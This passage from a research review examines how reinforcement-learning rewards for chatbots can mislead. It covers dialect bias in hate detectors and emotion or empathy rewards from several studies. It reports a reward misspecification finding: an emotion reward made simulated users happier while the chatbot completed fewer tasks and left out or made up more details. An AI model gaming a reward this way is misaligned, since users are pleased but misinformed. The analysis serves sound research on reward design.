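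Detecting agreement was harder still, with a best F1 score of 0.46 for agreement with the preceding comment. A reward based on such a classifier would cover a harm that the usual reward leaves out, but it would often be wrong about individual replies.

### False alarms about dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for false alarms in two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train hate detectors. Crowdworkers had labeled about 25,000 tweets in one collection as hateful, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the other as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Sap and colleagues used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate whether it was in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, or white-aligned English. They then trained a classifier on each collection and compared each classifier's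 errors on the two dialects.

| Training data | Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Non-offensive tweet classed as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive or hateful tweet classed as neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 tweets | Non-abusive tweet classed as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive, hateful or spam tweet classed as none of these | 4.2% | 30.5% |

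Both classifiers wrongly flagged far more harmless sentences in African American English than in white-aligned English, where they missed far more hate. A chatbot trained with either one would lose reward for harmless sentences in African American English and keep it for some insults in white-aligned English.

A developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the false alarms. The classifier trained on the smaller collection correctly classified 94 per cent of the tweets in African American English and 88 per cent of those in white-aligned English. For accuracy to be that high with so many false alarms, the crowdworkers must have labeled at least seven in eight of the African American English test tweets as offensive. Errors were counted against those same labels, so if the crowdworkers and the classifier both mistook a friendly tweet for an offensive one, it counts as correct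 in the table. The real rate of false alarms may therefore be higher.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets from people who had reported their own race, so they didn't have to infer race from vocabulary. The classifier trained on the smaller collection labeled tweets by African American users offensive 1.5 times as often as tweets by white users. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison assumes the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found the same bias with all five.

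### How training enlarges a small difference in scores

Training with a hate-detection reward can remove harmless speech from a chatbot even if the detector never classes that speech as toxic. Suppose a chatbot has two harmless ways of saying the same thing and uses each half the time. The detector gives one a toxicity score of 0.1 and the other 0.4. A website that removes comments scoring above 0.5 would publish both, and an accuracy test with that threshold would find no error.

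As rewards, the scores become 0.9 and 0.6. At the trained optimum, the original odds between two replies are multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β). With β = 0.1, that factor is e³, or about 20, so the split changes from 50:50 to about 95:5. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because the change amounts to only about 0.5 nats, whereas Faal and colleagues set a KL target of 18 for their training.

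Real differences in score can be much larger. Sap and colleagues report that Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 0.95, although speakers of African American English understand the second sentence as inoffensive. With the same β, the odds would shift by a factor of about 7,300. A reward with a cut-off, such as the −1 or +1 used by Villate-Castillo and colleagues, would leave the invented pair at 50:50 because both phrasings score below 0.5, but it would still penalize the sentence that scores 0.95.

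### What detoxified models lose

The closest evidence on what happens to a trained model comes from other detoxification methods. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four of them to GPT-2: further training on non-toxic comments, two ways of steering the model as it wrote, and picking the least toxic of ten outputs. None used reinforcement learning, but all four relied on labeled comments from Civil Comments, which Faal and colleagues also used to train their reward classifier.

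Xu and colleagues measured perplexity on harmless tweets to see what the models had lost. They paired tweets in African American English with white-aligned versions of the same tweets, so the two sets differed in dialect but hardly in content. Another set mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates text, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the identity tweets.

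Stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. Before any steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English. With GeDi, which mixes in the probabilities of a second, smaller model, the ratio rose to almost 400 at the strongest setting. That setting would ruin a model for most purposes, so the trend matters more than the number. The gap widened with every method whose perplexity was measured.

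Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 tweet openings with those of the original GPT-2. They rated the detoxified models lower for topic, fluency and style when the opening was in African American English. Xu and colleagues argue that people who speak the dialect may have to switch to white-aligned English for such a system to work properly. They also mention Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

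Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found similar losses in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, again without reinforcement learning. They removed web pages from its training data if Perspective scored them above a limit. The strictest limit, 0.05, left 22 per cent of the pages. The resulting model predicted all kinds of text less well, but its predictions worsened more for text about female actors than male actors, and more for African American English than white-aligned English. The unfiltered model had predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other ethnic group, but filtering worsened predictions most for this group, creating a new disadvantage.

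These results only partly apply to reinforcement learning. A model trained on filtered text never reads what the filter removes, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already read it, and the reward acts on what that model writes. The formula predicts that the chatbot will write less about the groups the detector associates with toxicity. We can infer little from it about whether the chatbot will understand those groups' messages less well, so that would have to be tested.

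People also disagree about what a chatbot should write. Welbl and colleagues think it is unsafe for a language model to use reclaimed slurs, insults that a group has adopted for itself, because a model has no identity of its own. That is a reasonable argument against using slurs, but not a reason for a chatbot to avoid the word "gay" when a gay man asks for advice about his marriage.

Perplexity, the usual check on quality, can miss this kind of avoidance. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by at most −(ln ε)/n per token on a text of n tokens. This is because each text keeps at least ε times its original probability, and the loss is averaged over all n tokens. A filter that blocked each text about female actors with 99% probability would raise the loss on a 100-token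 text by at most 0.046, compared with the unfiltered model's loss of about 2.4.

The same argument applies to the optimum of reinforcement learning. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reply's probability falls by more than a factor of exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, which is enough to remove a reply almost entirely. Yet perplexity on a 100-token reply would rise by at most 11 per cent. A chatbot could therefore nearly stop mentioning a group with little change in its perplexity.

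### Newer detectors and preference models

Commercial detectors still missed hate and flagged speech that wasn't hateful in 2025. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. The services often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate. They wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, counterspeech and comments about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. Implicit hate may contain no slurs or group names, as in a sentence that ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

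False alarms on counterspeech are a particular problem for a chatbot, because an objection to a racist joke often has to name the group or repeat the insult. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the detector now gives the objection a score of 0.4 and the cheerful agreement 0.1. Together, these two errors would raise agreement from 30 per cent to about 94 per cent of replies at β = 0.1.

Replacing the detector with a preference reward model doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 such models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, then used grammar and spelling rules to rewrite the prompts and replies in African American English. All 17 models picked the better reply less often after the rewriting, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model preferred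 a refusal when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but preferred the reply that gave a number when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The evidence that these models penalize African American English itself is weaker. All 17 scored the replies rewritten by rules lower than the originals, but speakers of the dialect had rated text produced with such rules as only moderately natural. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no clear difference. Some of the penalty on the rewritten replies may therefore have been for awkward writing. Mire and colleagues also report that when a prompt is in African American English, the models give higher scores to replies in mainstream English. They didn't train a chatbot with any of the models,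 so the effect on a chatbot's replies is still a prediction.

### One tool in four roles

Many of these studies depend on Perspective, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 as a free service for scoring comments. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other detectors, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion and 29 to filter training data, while 18 critiqued it. The survey has no separate category for using Perspective as a reward, as Wu and colleagues did.

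One tool has thus supplied the labels, the filter, the reward and the grade, so none of these stages catches its errors. Suppose it gives a high toxicity score to a harmless sentence about a gay couple. A dataset based on its scores labels the sentence toxic, and a filter removes similar sentences from the training data. The reward then makes the chatbot less likely to write them. In the final evaluation, a chatbot that avoids the subject scores better than one that doesn't.

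Only human readers are likely to notice a detector's mistakes. When Welbl and colleagues had people rate text from strongly detoxified models, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Among the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30 per cent contained the word "gay". Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 22 per cent of openings taken from tweets in African American English, compared with 14 per cent for white-aligned English. Human raters found little toxicity in the continuations for either dialect and no clear difference between them.

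Jigsaw's scale helps explain why high scores became so unreliable. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of texts, half of which were toxic, so a score of 0.7 means a 70 per cent chance of toxicity only where half of all texts are toxic. If just 1 per cent of a chatbot's replies are toxic, and the scores otherwise behave as they did on Jigsaw's set, a reply with the same score has about a 2 per cent chance of being toxic. As reinforcement learning succeeds in making toxic replies rarer, a larger share of the remaining penalties falls on harmless ones, so the reward becomes less reliable.

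Hartmann and colleagues list further problems, some of which outside developers could not have seen. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which nearly halved the number of toxic prompts. Results from different years are therefore hard to compare. Scores also varied between languages. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A Hindi-speaking chatbot trained with this reward could use the insult with almost no penalty.

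Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its stated reasons are that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. After that date, nobody can repeat Wu and colleagues' experiment with the same reward. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will allow comparisons on those texts. However, stored scores are no use for training a chatbot with reinforcement learning, which requires scoring new replies.

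The obvious replacements have some of the same faults. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its documentation includes a warning about bias against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's moderation service uses a model name that always points to the latest version, so the scores can change without notice. Open guard models let developers write their own definition of harm into the prompt, so the result depends on that wording. Developers who use a downloadable model for reinforcement learning can at least keep a fixed copy and run the same reward again.

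### Remedies

Sap and colleagues tried to improve the labels. They asked crowdworkers to judge 1,351 tweets, telling some workers which dialect a tweet was probably in and encouraging others to consider the author's likely race. Workers given neither prompt said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5 per cent of judgements. The share fell to 33.1 per cent among those told the dialect and 30.1 per cent among those encouraged to consider race. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms better instructions would prevent.

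The identity labels in Faal and colleagues' classifier have also not been proven to prevent false alarms. Xu and colleagues suggest better datasets and training methods that avoid relying on misleading associations in the data, but they tested neither and describe existing training methods of this kind as far from perfect.

Baheti and colleagues changed a chatbot's behaviour through imitation training. They fine-tuned DialoGPT on replies that their classifiers had rated as neutral towards the previous comment, using only threads without offensive comments. In the human evaluation on 250 offensive threads, agreement fell only from 21 to 17 per cent, and offensive replies fell from 26 to 18 per cent. The main evidence on reinforcement learning with a reward that takes the conversation into account comes from an experiment by Villate-Castillo and colleagues, which didn't compare dialects or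 identity groups.

Hartmann and colleagues make the most far-reaching proposals, setting out ten requirements for a successor to Perspective. Their proposals are also the least tested, because they have not built or tested a detector that meets the requirements. They say a detector should consider who is speaking, whom the comment targets and what came before, which would help it tell a reclaimed slur from an attack. Its score should show how much people agree that a text is toxic, and affected communities should help define toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that collecting details about speakers puts the privacy of vulnerable people at risk.

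A developer can check a reward for dialect bias before training by having the detector score both versions of existing matched texts, such as the tweets of Xu and colleagues. Dividing the average difference in score by β and taking the exponential gives a rough forecast of how much training will shift the odds between the dialects. At β = 0.1, an average difference of only 0.05 would multiply the odds by about 1.6 in favor of one dialect.

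## How can a reward measure whether a reply is emotionally appropriate?

A reply can pass every hate detector and still be the wrong thing to tell someone in distress. To train a chatbot to reply appropriately, researchers need a reward that is higher when a reply suits the user's feelings. They have defined a suitable reply in four ways: it sounds positive, it expresses a chosen emotion or as much empathy as a human reply, it leaves the user feeling better, or it contains recognised acts of empathy. Each definition produces a different reward, and these can favour opposite replies.

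### One exchange, four rewards

Suppose a user writes, "My dog died last night. I keep listening for her at the door." A cheerful reply might be, "She had a wonderful life, and you'll love choosing a new puppy!" A sober one might be, "I'm so sorry. The house must feel very quiet without her. How long did you have her?" The scores below are invented but consistent with how each reward works.

| What the reward measures | Cheerful reply | Sober reply |
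|---|---|---|
| Probability that the reply is positive | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Match with a human reply that offers sympathy, understanding and a question | 0.0005 | 0.43 |
| Match with a human reply that offers only sympathy | 0.07 | 0.008 |
| Probability that the user's next message is positive | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Acts of empathy, from 0 to 6 | 1 | 6 |

A sentiment classifier gives the cheerful reply a high score for words like "wonderful" and "love". At β = 0.1, the gap of 0.85 would multiply the odds of the cheerful reply by about 4,900. Saleh and colleagues' emoji-based sentiment score also measures tone.

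A reward for a chosen emotion favors the cheerful reply if the developer chooses joy and the sober one if the developer chooses sympathy. Rewarding replies for matching a human reply avoids this choice, but the reward then depends on what the person happened to write. For example, if the person wrote "Oh no, so sorry!", the sober reply loses reward for asking a question, because the human reply doesn't contain one.

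The reward based on the user's next message favours the sober reply only slightly, because a grieving person who feels understood may answer, "Twelve years. I miss her so much." A classifier would score that message as negative, although the user may be glad to have written it. A user hurt by the cheerful reply might just write "Thanks", which the classifier would score as positive. If enough users responded this way, the cheerful reply would earn the higher reward.

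The 0-to-6 scale used in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers. It gives up to two points each for emotional reactions (such as warmth or compassion), interpretations (which communicate an understanding of the person's feelings and experiences) and explorations (which ask about them). The sober reply does all three. But a reply like it would also score 6 if the user had only asked how to arrange a cremation, so the scale can't show whether the user wanted empathy or information.

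### Predicting the user's next message

In *HappyBot*, Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019) argued that a chatbot should be rewarded for how the user will feel about its reply. They objected to choosing the reply's emotion in advance because the developer would already have to know which emotion was appropriate.

The reward came from two BERT models. The first was trained to tell positive from negative text, using a standard sentiment dataset and descriptions of emotional situations from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of about 25,000 conversations in which one person describes an emotional experience and another responds. This classifier was about 91 per cent accurate and was used to label users' messages in conversations. The second model was then trained to predict the label of the user's next message from the user's last message and the chatbot's reply, and its score was the reward.

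The chatbot was a small recurrent network that read the last two turns. Shin and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, using a linear model to estimate the baseline at each word. To keep the replies readable they mixed in imitation training, so the loss was

L = λ · L(reinforcement) + (1 − λ) · L(imitation)

where λ sets the weight of the reward. They compared this chatbot with one trained only by imitation, one that also learned to recognise the user's emotion, and one rewarded for the positive sentiment of its own reply. Three crowdworkers rated each chatbot's replies in 50 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5.

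| Replies | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.01 | 3.17 | 2.97 |
| Imitation plus emotion recognition | 2.98 | 3.25 | 2.95 |
| Reward for the reply's own sentiment | 3.18 | 3.19 | 3.14 |
| Reward for the user's predicted sentiment | 3.33 | 3.59 | 3.33 |
| Human | 3.65 | 3.75 | 3.72 |

The predicted-sentiment reward closed about half of the empathy gap between the imitation-trained chatbot and people. In one example, a user described freezing when it was their turn to board a roller coaster. The chatbot rewarded for its own sentiment answered that this sounded like a lot of fun, while the one rewarded for the user's sentiment guessed that the user had been scared.

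However, the improvement may have come from reading the previous message rather than from predicting the user's reaction. The classifier behind the simpler reward read only the reply, whereas the predictor also read the message before it. A cheerful answer to a frightening story could therefore lose reward for not fitting the conversation, even if the predictor had learned little about people's reactions. The ratings are consistent with this explanation, since the lead over the simpler reward was 0.41 points for relevance and only 0.15 for empathy. A fairer control would have scored the reply's own sentiment using the conversation as well.

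The predictor was also often wrong, matching the first classifier's label about 71 per cent of the time. If the two models' errors were independent and the first classifier was as accurate on chat messages as in its own test, only about 67 per cent of the predictions would match the true sentiment. No predictor could be perfect, because two people may react differently to the same reply.

*Put Chatbot into Its Interlocutor's Shoes* (Su, Jhan and colleagues, 2021) used another chatbot to write the user's next message and an emotion classifier to score that message. The researchers represented each emotion as a point with two coordinates, one for pleasantness and one for arousal. Joy, for example, is at (0.85, 0.15). The reward depended on how close the next message came to a chosen emotion. A second term rewarded replies to which an ordinary language model assigned high probability, which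 kept the conversation coherent.

One of the chosen emotions was anxiety. Before training, the squared distance between the other chatbot's answers and the point for anxiety was about 1.8. After Su and colleagues trained the chatbot with two conversation partners, the squared distance was about 0.5 for a third partner that wasn't used in training. A reward based on the next message can therefore teach a chatbot to upset people as readily as to comfort them, depending on which emotion is the target.

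### Adding acts of empathy

Sharma and colleagues built PARTNER to help volunteers on TalkLife, a peer-support platform for mental health. The model takes a post from someone seeking support and a volunteer's draft reply, then edits the reply to make it more empathetic. They point out that computing research usually defines empathy as warmth, while psychotherapy research puts more emphasis on communicating an understanding of the other person's experience, so they chose a reward that counts interpretations and explorations as well as emotional reactions.

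PARTNER works through the reply two sentences at a time. It can insert a new sentence in any of three positions, replace either sentence or stop. If it makes an edit, it also writes the new sentence. The total reward is

r = 1.0 · r(empathy) + 10 · r(fluency) + 0.1 · r(coherence) + 0.1 · r(specificity)

The empathy term is the edited reply's score on the 0-to-6 scale minus the original's. A reply that already scores 6 can't gain from further edits, so stopping maximizes the empathy term. Fluency is the inverse of the reply's perplexity under GPT-2. Coherence comes from a classifier trained to tell whether two sentences belong to the same reply.

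The specificity term combines, with equal weight, the log-probability of the reply given the post and the log-probability of the post given the reply. A reply such as "I understand how you feel" could follow almost any post, so it does little to help a language model predict the post. It therefore earns less reward than a reply that addresses what the person wrote.

The researchers started with 3.33 million exchanges about mental health, most of which showed little empathy. Few pairs of low- and high-empathy replies to the same post existed, so they made their own by deleting highly empathetic sentences from good replies. They initialised the model from DialoGPT and trained it to put the deleted sentences back. They then trained it with REINFORCE for 20,000 steps, using the average of the last 100 rewards as the baseline.

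PARTNER's edits raised the empathy score by an average of 0.75 points after the first stage and 1.64 after reinforcement learning. The next best system, MIME, which writes a new reply by partly mimicking the user's emotion, reached 1.21, and its replies were very repetitive. PARTNER's perplexity rose only from 7.19 to 7.36, which lowered the fluency reward by about 0.03 points, while the increase in empathy added 0.89.

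The empathy reward and these results came from the same classifier, which was only about 80 per cent accurate. Six graduate students in clinical psychology provided better evidence by comparing PARTNER's edits with other systems' replies to the same posts. They preferred PARTNER for empathy and specificity over every system from earlier research, but found DialoGPT more fluent. They preferred edits written by people with clinical training to PARTNER's in 80 to 90 per cent of cases. The comparisons did not include the volunteers' unedited replies, so they don't show whether PARTNER improved them.

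The extra rewards for coherence and specificity made little difference. Removing either one lowered the empathy gain from 1.64 to 1.61 and left the automatic measure of specificity almost unchanged. The students preferred the full model's empathy to that of the versions missing one of these rewards in about 55 per cent of cases.

Individual edits show what the empathy score can and can't detect. A volunteer had replied "I feel the same" to someone who felt that nobody cared about their existence. PARTNER added that it is hard to find others who can relate, which responds to what the person wrote. In another exchange, a user feared losing their only two friends, and the volunteer asked what had happened. PARTNER added "That's awful" and a second question that largely repeated the first. The second question looks like an exploration, but a friend probably wouldn't ask it.

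Before training, the researchers removed posts with unsafe phrases, such as explicit mentions of suicide. That was a sensible precaution, but it means the results don't cover some of the conversations where a misjudged reply could do the most harm.

### Matching a human reply

Some situations call for only a few words, and more empathy isn't always better. In *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore rewarded a chatbot for matching the level of empathy in a person's reply to the same message. They called the method EmpRL.

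Three classifiers assign a reply the label "no", "weak" or "strong", one for emotional reactions, one for interpretations and one for explorations. The program labels the human reply first, then measures how well the classifiers' probabilities for the chatbot's reply fit those labels. The measure is the cross-entropy, which for a definite label is minus the logarithm of the probability given to it. The reward is

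R = exp(−[CE(reaction) + CE(interpretation) + CE(exploration)])

The exponential undoes the logarithms, so R is the product of the three probabilities, and a single mismatch can remove nearly all the reward. In the dog example, suppose the classifiers give the sober reply a probability of 0.8 for a strong reaction, 0.6 for a strong interpretation and 0.9 for a strong exploration. If the human reply is strong in all three, the reward is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.43. If the human reply offers only sympathy, the relevant probabilities are 0.8 for a strong reaction, 0.2 for no interpretation and 0.05 for no exploration, and the reward falls to 0.008.

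The chatbot doesn't see the human reply when it writes its own, so its best strategy is to show the level of empathy that people usually show in such a situation. The reward thus trains it to imitate people's level of empathy, whatever wording it uses. If the people in the data tend to dismiss a certain kind of worry, the chatbot will get a higher reward for dismissing it too.

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, on EmpatheticDialogues and then trained it with PPO and a KL penalty. They used an F1 score, averaged over the three kinds of act, to measure how well its empathy levels matched those of the human replies. Reinforcement learning raised this score from 65.7 to 69.4 per cent. It also made the wording more varied, but raised perplexity from 11.95 to 12.90. Without the KL penalty, perplexity reached 14.49 after only 600 steps, while the full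 method was trained for 1,600.

Three graduate students from the research team also rated replies in 100 conversations, without knowing which system had written each reply. CEM and CASE in the table are earlier systems designed for empathetic conversation.

| System | Match with human empathy levels | Empathy rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 63.3% | 2.22 |
| CASE | 64.7% | 2.27 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 67.7% | 3.20 |
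| EmpRL | 69.4% | 3.73 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 64.8% | 4.19 |

ChatGPT matched the human levels about as well as CASE did, yet its empathy rating was almost two points higher. In direct comparisons with EmpRL, the raters preferred ChatGPT's reply in 44 per cent of conversations and EmpRL's in 10 per cent. The raters evidently valued something in ChatGPT's replies that the reward did not measure. Ma and colleagues see it as a drawback that 47 per cent of ChatGPT's replies restated the user's emotion and then added some information.

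EmpRL did much better than Llama 3, a model about 36 times as large. But the raters didn't score the version of T5 from before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their ratings how much of EmpRL's empathy came from the reward. Only the match score isolates the reward's effect, and it comes from the same classifiers as the reward.

### Comparing replies to the same message

If the reward depends only on the user's next emotion, it reflects the situation more than the reply. Whatever the chatbot writes next, a user who has just learned that every hotel is full will probably be annoyed, and one who has just received a booking reference will probably be pleased.

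Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, dealt with this problem by scoring each reply relative to other replies to the same message. Their system, LUSTER, helps people find hotels, trains and restaurants. At each turn it samples six replies. A simulated user reacts to each one with an emotion, which counts as +1 if it is positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. The program then turns the six scores into advantages, as GRPO does:

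emotion advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation

Suppose all hotels are full, and five of six replies leave the user dissatisfied and the sixth leaves them neutral. The average score is −0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so the neutral one gets +2.24 and the others get −0.45 each. If the user has just received a booking, five replies may leave them satisfied and one neutral, and the neutral one gets −2.24. A neutral reaction therefore brings a large reward in the first conversation and a large penalty in the second. If all six replies produce the same emotion, the comparison provides no training signal, and Feng and colleagues discard the group.

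Dividing by the standard deviation can hide how much better one reply is than the others. If five replies leave the user dissatisfied, the sixth gets +2.24 whether it leaves them neutral or satisfied, although the second result is twice the improvement. The division can also magnify the simulated user's mistakes. If six replies are equally good but the simulated user misreacts to one, that reply gets a reward or penalty of the same size. None of the experiments compares the relative score with an absolute one, so the case for it rests on the reasoning above.

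Feng and colleagues also trained the system for task success, and they tested the two rewards separately and together in 3,000 simulated conversations per system. Sentiment in the table is the simulated user's average score on a scale from −1 to +1. The error rate covers details that a reply leaves out or makes up.

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model | Task success | Sentiment | Errors |
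|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% |
| Imitation with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Plus emotion reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Plus success reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Plus both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

The emotion reward alone made the simulated users happiest, but fewer of them got what they had asked for. Feng and colleagues suggest that a reply can produce a positive reaction even when its information is incomplete or made up. Adding the emotion reward to the success reward slightly improved both sentiment and success. With another model, Phi-3.5-mini, it raised success only from 50.8 to 51.2 per cent, and sentiment fell from 0.324 to 0.316. The benefit of the emotion reward seems small and depends on the model.

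People recruited online then used the systems to complete assigned tasks and reported how they felt afterwards. LUSTER scored 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for the version without emotion labels or reinforcement learning. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of the labels and the two rewards, and Feng and colleagues don't report the difference as statistically significant. LUSTER asked clarifying questions in 73 per cent of conversations, up from 53 per cent, and ended more conversations warmly. It sometimes asked too many questions. After one user had received all the information and written "ok cool thanks!", it asked where they wanted to travel.

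### How reliable are emotion classifiers?

All of these rewards depend on how well a program can infer emotion or empathy from text. The researchers report the following results for their own classifiers.

| Study | What the classifier had to identify | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Positive or negative text | About 91% accuracy |
| Shin and colleagues | Sentiment of the user's next message | About 71% accuracy |
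| Sharma and colleagues | Level of empathy in a reply | About 80% accuracy |
| Su and colleagues | Emotion in a message | Up to 82% accuracy |
| Feng and colleagues | The simulated user's emotion, out of seven | 52.1% macro F1 |

These figures come from different tests and aren't directly comparable, but classifiers did best when they only had to tell positive from negative. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each emotion, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. The simulated user in LUSTER had the lowest score, and the emotion reward depended only on that user's emotions. Merging seven emotions into positive, neutral and negative should remove some of the errors, since confusing "excited" with "satisfied" no longer matters.

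A high accuracy score can also be misleading. Ma and colleagues trained their empathy classifiers on 3,084 pairs of posts and replies from mental health forums on Reddit. Of these replies, 2,604 contained no interpretation, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 84 per cent of the time. Only 104 replies contained weak interpretation. The researchers then applied the classifiers to everyday conversations that differ a good deal from the forum posts, including happy ones about subjects like a trip to an amusement park.

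Measuring empathy is difficult partly because people disagree about it. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Ma and colleagues' three raters had received instructions and practised together, but their kappa was between 0.24 and 0.31 when they scored replies from 1 to 5. It rose to between 0.41 and 0.47 when they only had to choose the better of two replies or call a tie. Comparisons may therefore be a better basis for a reward than ratings, although Ziegler and colleagues' labelers also disagreed often when picking the most positive of four texts.

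Even if everyone agreed on the labels, they would describe the text, not the writer's feelings. In EmpatheticDialogues, each speaker was given an emotion label and described a situation that fitted it. A classifier trained on these labels, such as Su and colleagues' classifier, learns to recognise which emotion someone was writing about. The writer may not have felt that emotion while typing, and an upset user may write "I'm fine".

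*Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this gap. A recent emotion model gave a perfunctory "Thank you" a positivity score of 0.758. It gave only 0.583 to a message from someone who accepted that change would be hard but was committed to trying, perhaps because the message mentioned the difficulty. A chatbot rewarded with these scores would learn to prefer the perfunctory thanks.

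Kim and colleagues proposed rewarding replies after which the user expresses personal values, such as benevolence or self-direction. They had studied conversations in which people initially reported the highest level of distress and rated it again at the end. Those whose distress fell to 1 or 2 out of 5 expressed an average of 7.9 positive values in their last four messages, compared with 6.5 for those who ended at 3 or 4. People may talk about what matters to them because they already feel better, so this doesn't show that expressing values relieved their distress. Classifiers had to detect the values, so the proposed reward still depends on inferring a person's state of mind from text.

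Users' own ratings can reverse a classifier's ranking of systems. In the simulated conversations of Feng and colleagues, an older system called EmoLoop had the highest average sentiment of all the complete systems, 0.380 against LUSTER's 0.352. People who used both kinds of system rated LUSTER higher, at 4.22 out of 5 against 3.86 for EmoLoop. The classifier's score averages emotions during a conversation, while the users' ratings record how they felt at the end. Task success probably explains much of the reversal, since EmoLoop completed only 37 per cent of its simulated tasks and users were presumably happier when their task was completed.

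## Can a language model stand in for the user's feelings?

LUSTER took its reward from a simulated user whose reactions counted only as positive, neutral or negative. A large language model can simulate a user in more detail. Researchers give the model a character with an invented life, a current problem and an unspoken wish, then have the chatbot talk to that character. After each reply, the model estimates how the character's mood has changed, and the mood at the end of the conversation becomes the chatbot's reward.

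Simulated users can want different things, so advice that pleases one may irritate another, whereas a fixed classifier applies the same standard to everyone. The reward also covers the whole conversation, so a question that doesn't improve the user's mood at first can still be rewarded if it improves the conversation three turns later.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot this way at Tencent in *RLVER* ("reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards"). Their simulator comes from SAGE (Sentient Agent as a Judge), a framework that several of them had built to test the social skills of existing chatbots.

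### Building and running a simulated user

A language model first writes a persona from three sentences of everyday chat and a personality trait such as "active" or "passive". One persona is Li Jiajun, a 28-year-old singing teacher who works out, sometimes stays up too late reading and gets angry at anything that delays a solution.

The model then receives an event, such as wanting to break up with a partner, and one of eight hidden intentions. It uses these to write a background story with a timeline, the main conflicts and what the character has already tried to fix them. The story also specifies which kinds of reply will raise or lower the character's mood, so the standard for a good reply is set before the conversation begins.

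Each turn of the conversation has four steps:

1. The simulator reads the chatbot's reply and works out what the chatbot meant, whether the reply fits the hidden intention, and what the character thinks and feels about it.
2. It picks a number between −10 and +10, which the program adds to a running emotion score between 0 and 100.
3. The new score determines the character's mood. From 40 to 70 the character is neutral, and from 10 to 40 it is negative. At 100 it thanks the chatbot and says goodbye.
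4. A second prompt turns the analysis and the mood into the character's next message, which may hint at what the character needs but must not reveal the hidden intention.

The conversation ends when the score reaches 100, when it drops so low that the character leaves, or after a fixed number of turns. The reward is the final score divided by 100. Suppose a character's score starts at 50, and the character secretly wants praise for confronting a dishonest colleague. The chatbot opens with a list of tips, which lowers the score by 6. Its next reply recognises how much courage the confrontation took, which adds 9, and three more replies like it add 8 each. The conversation ends at 77, so the reward is 0.77.

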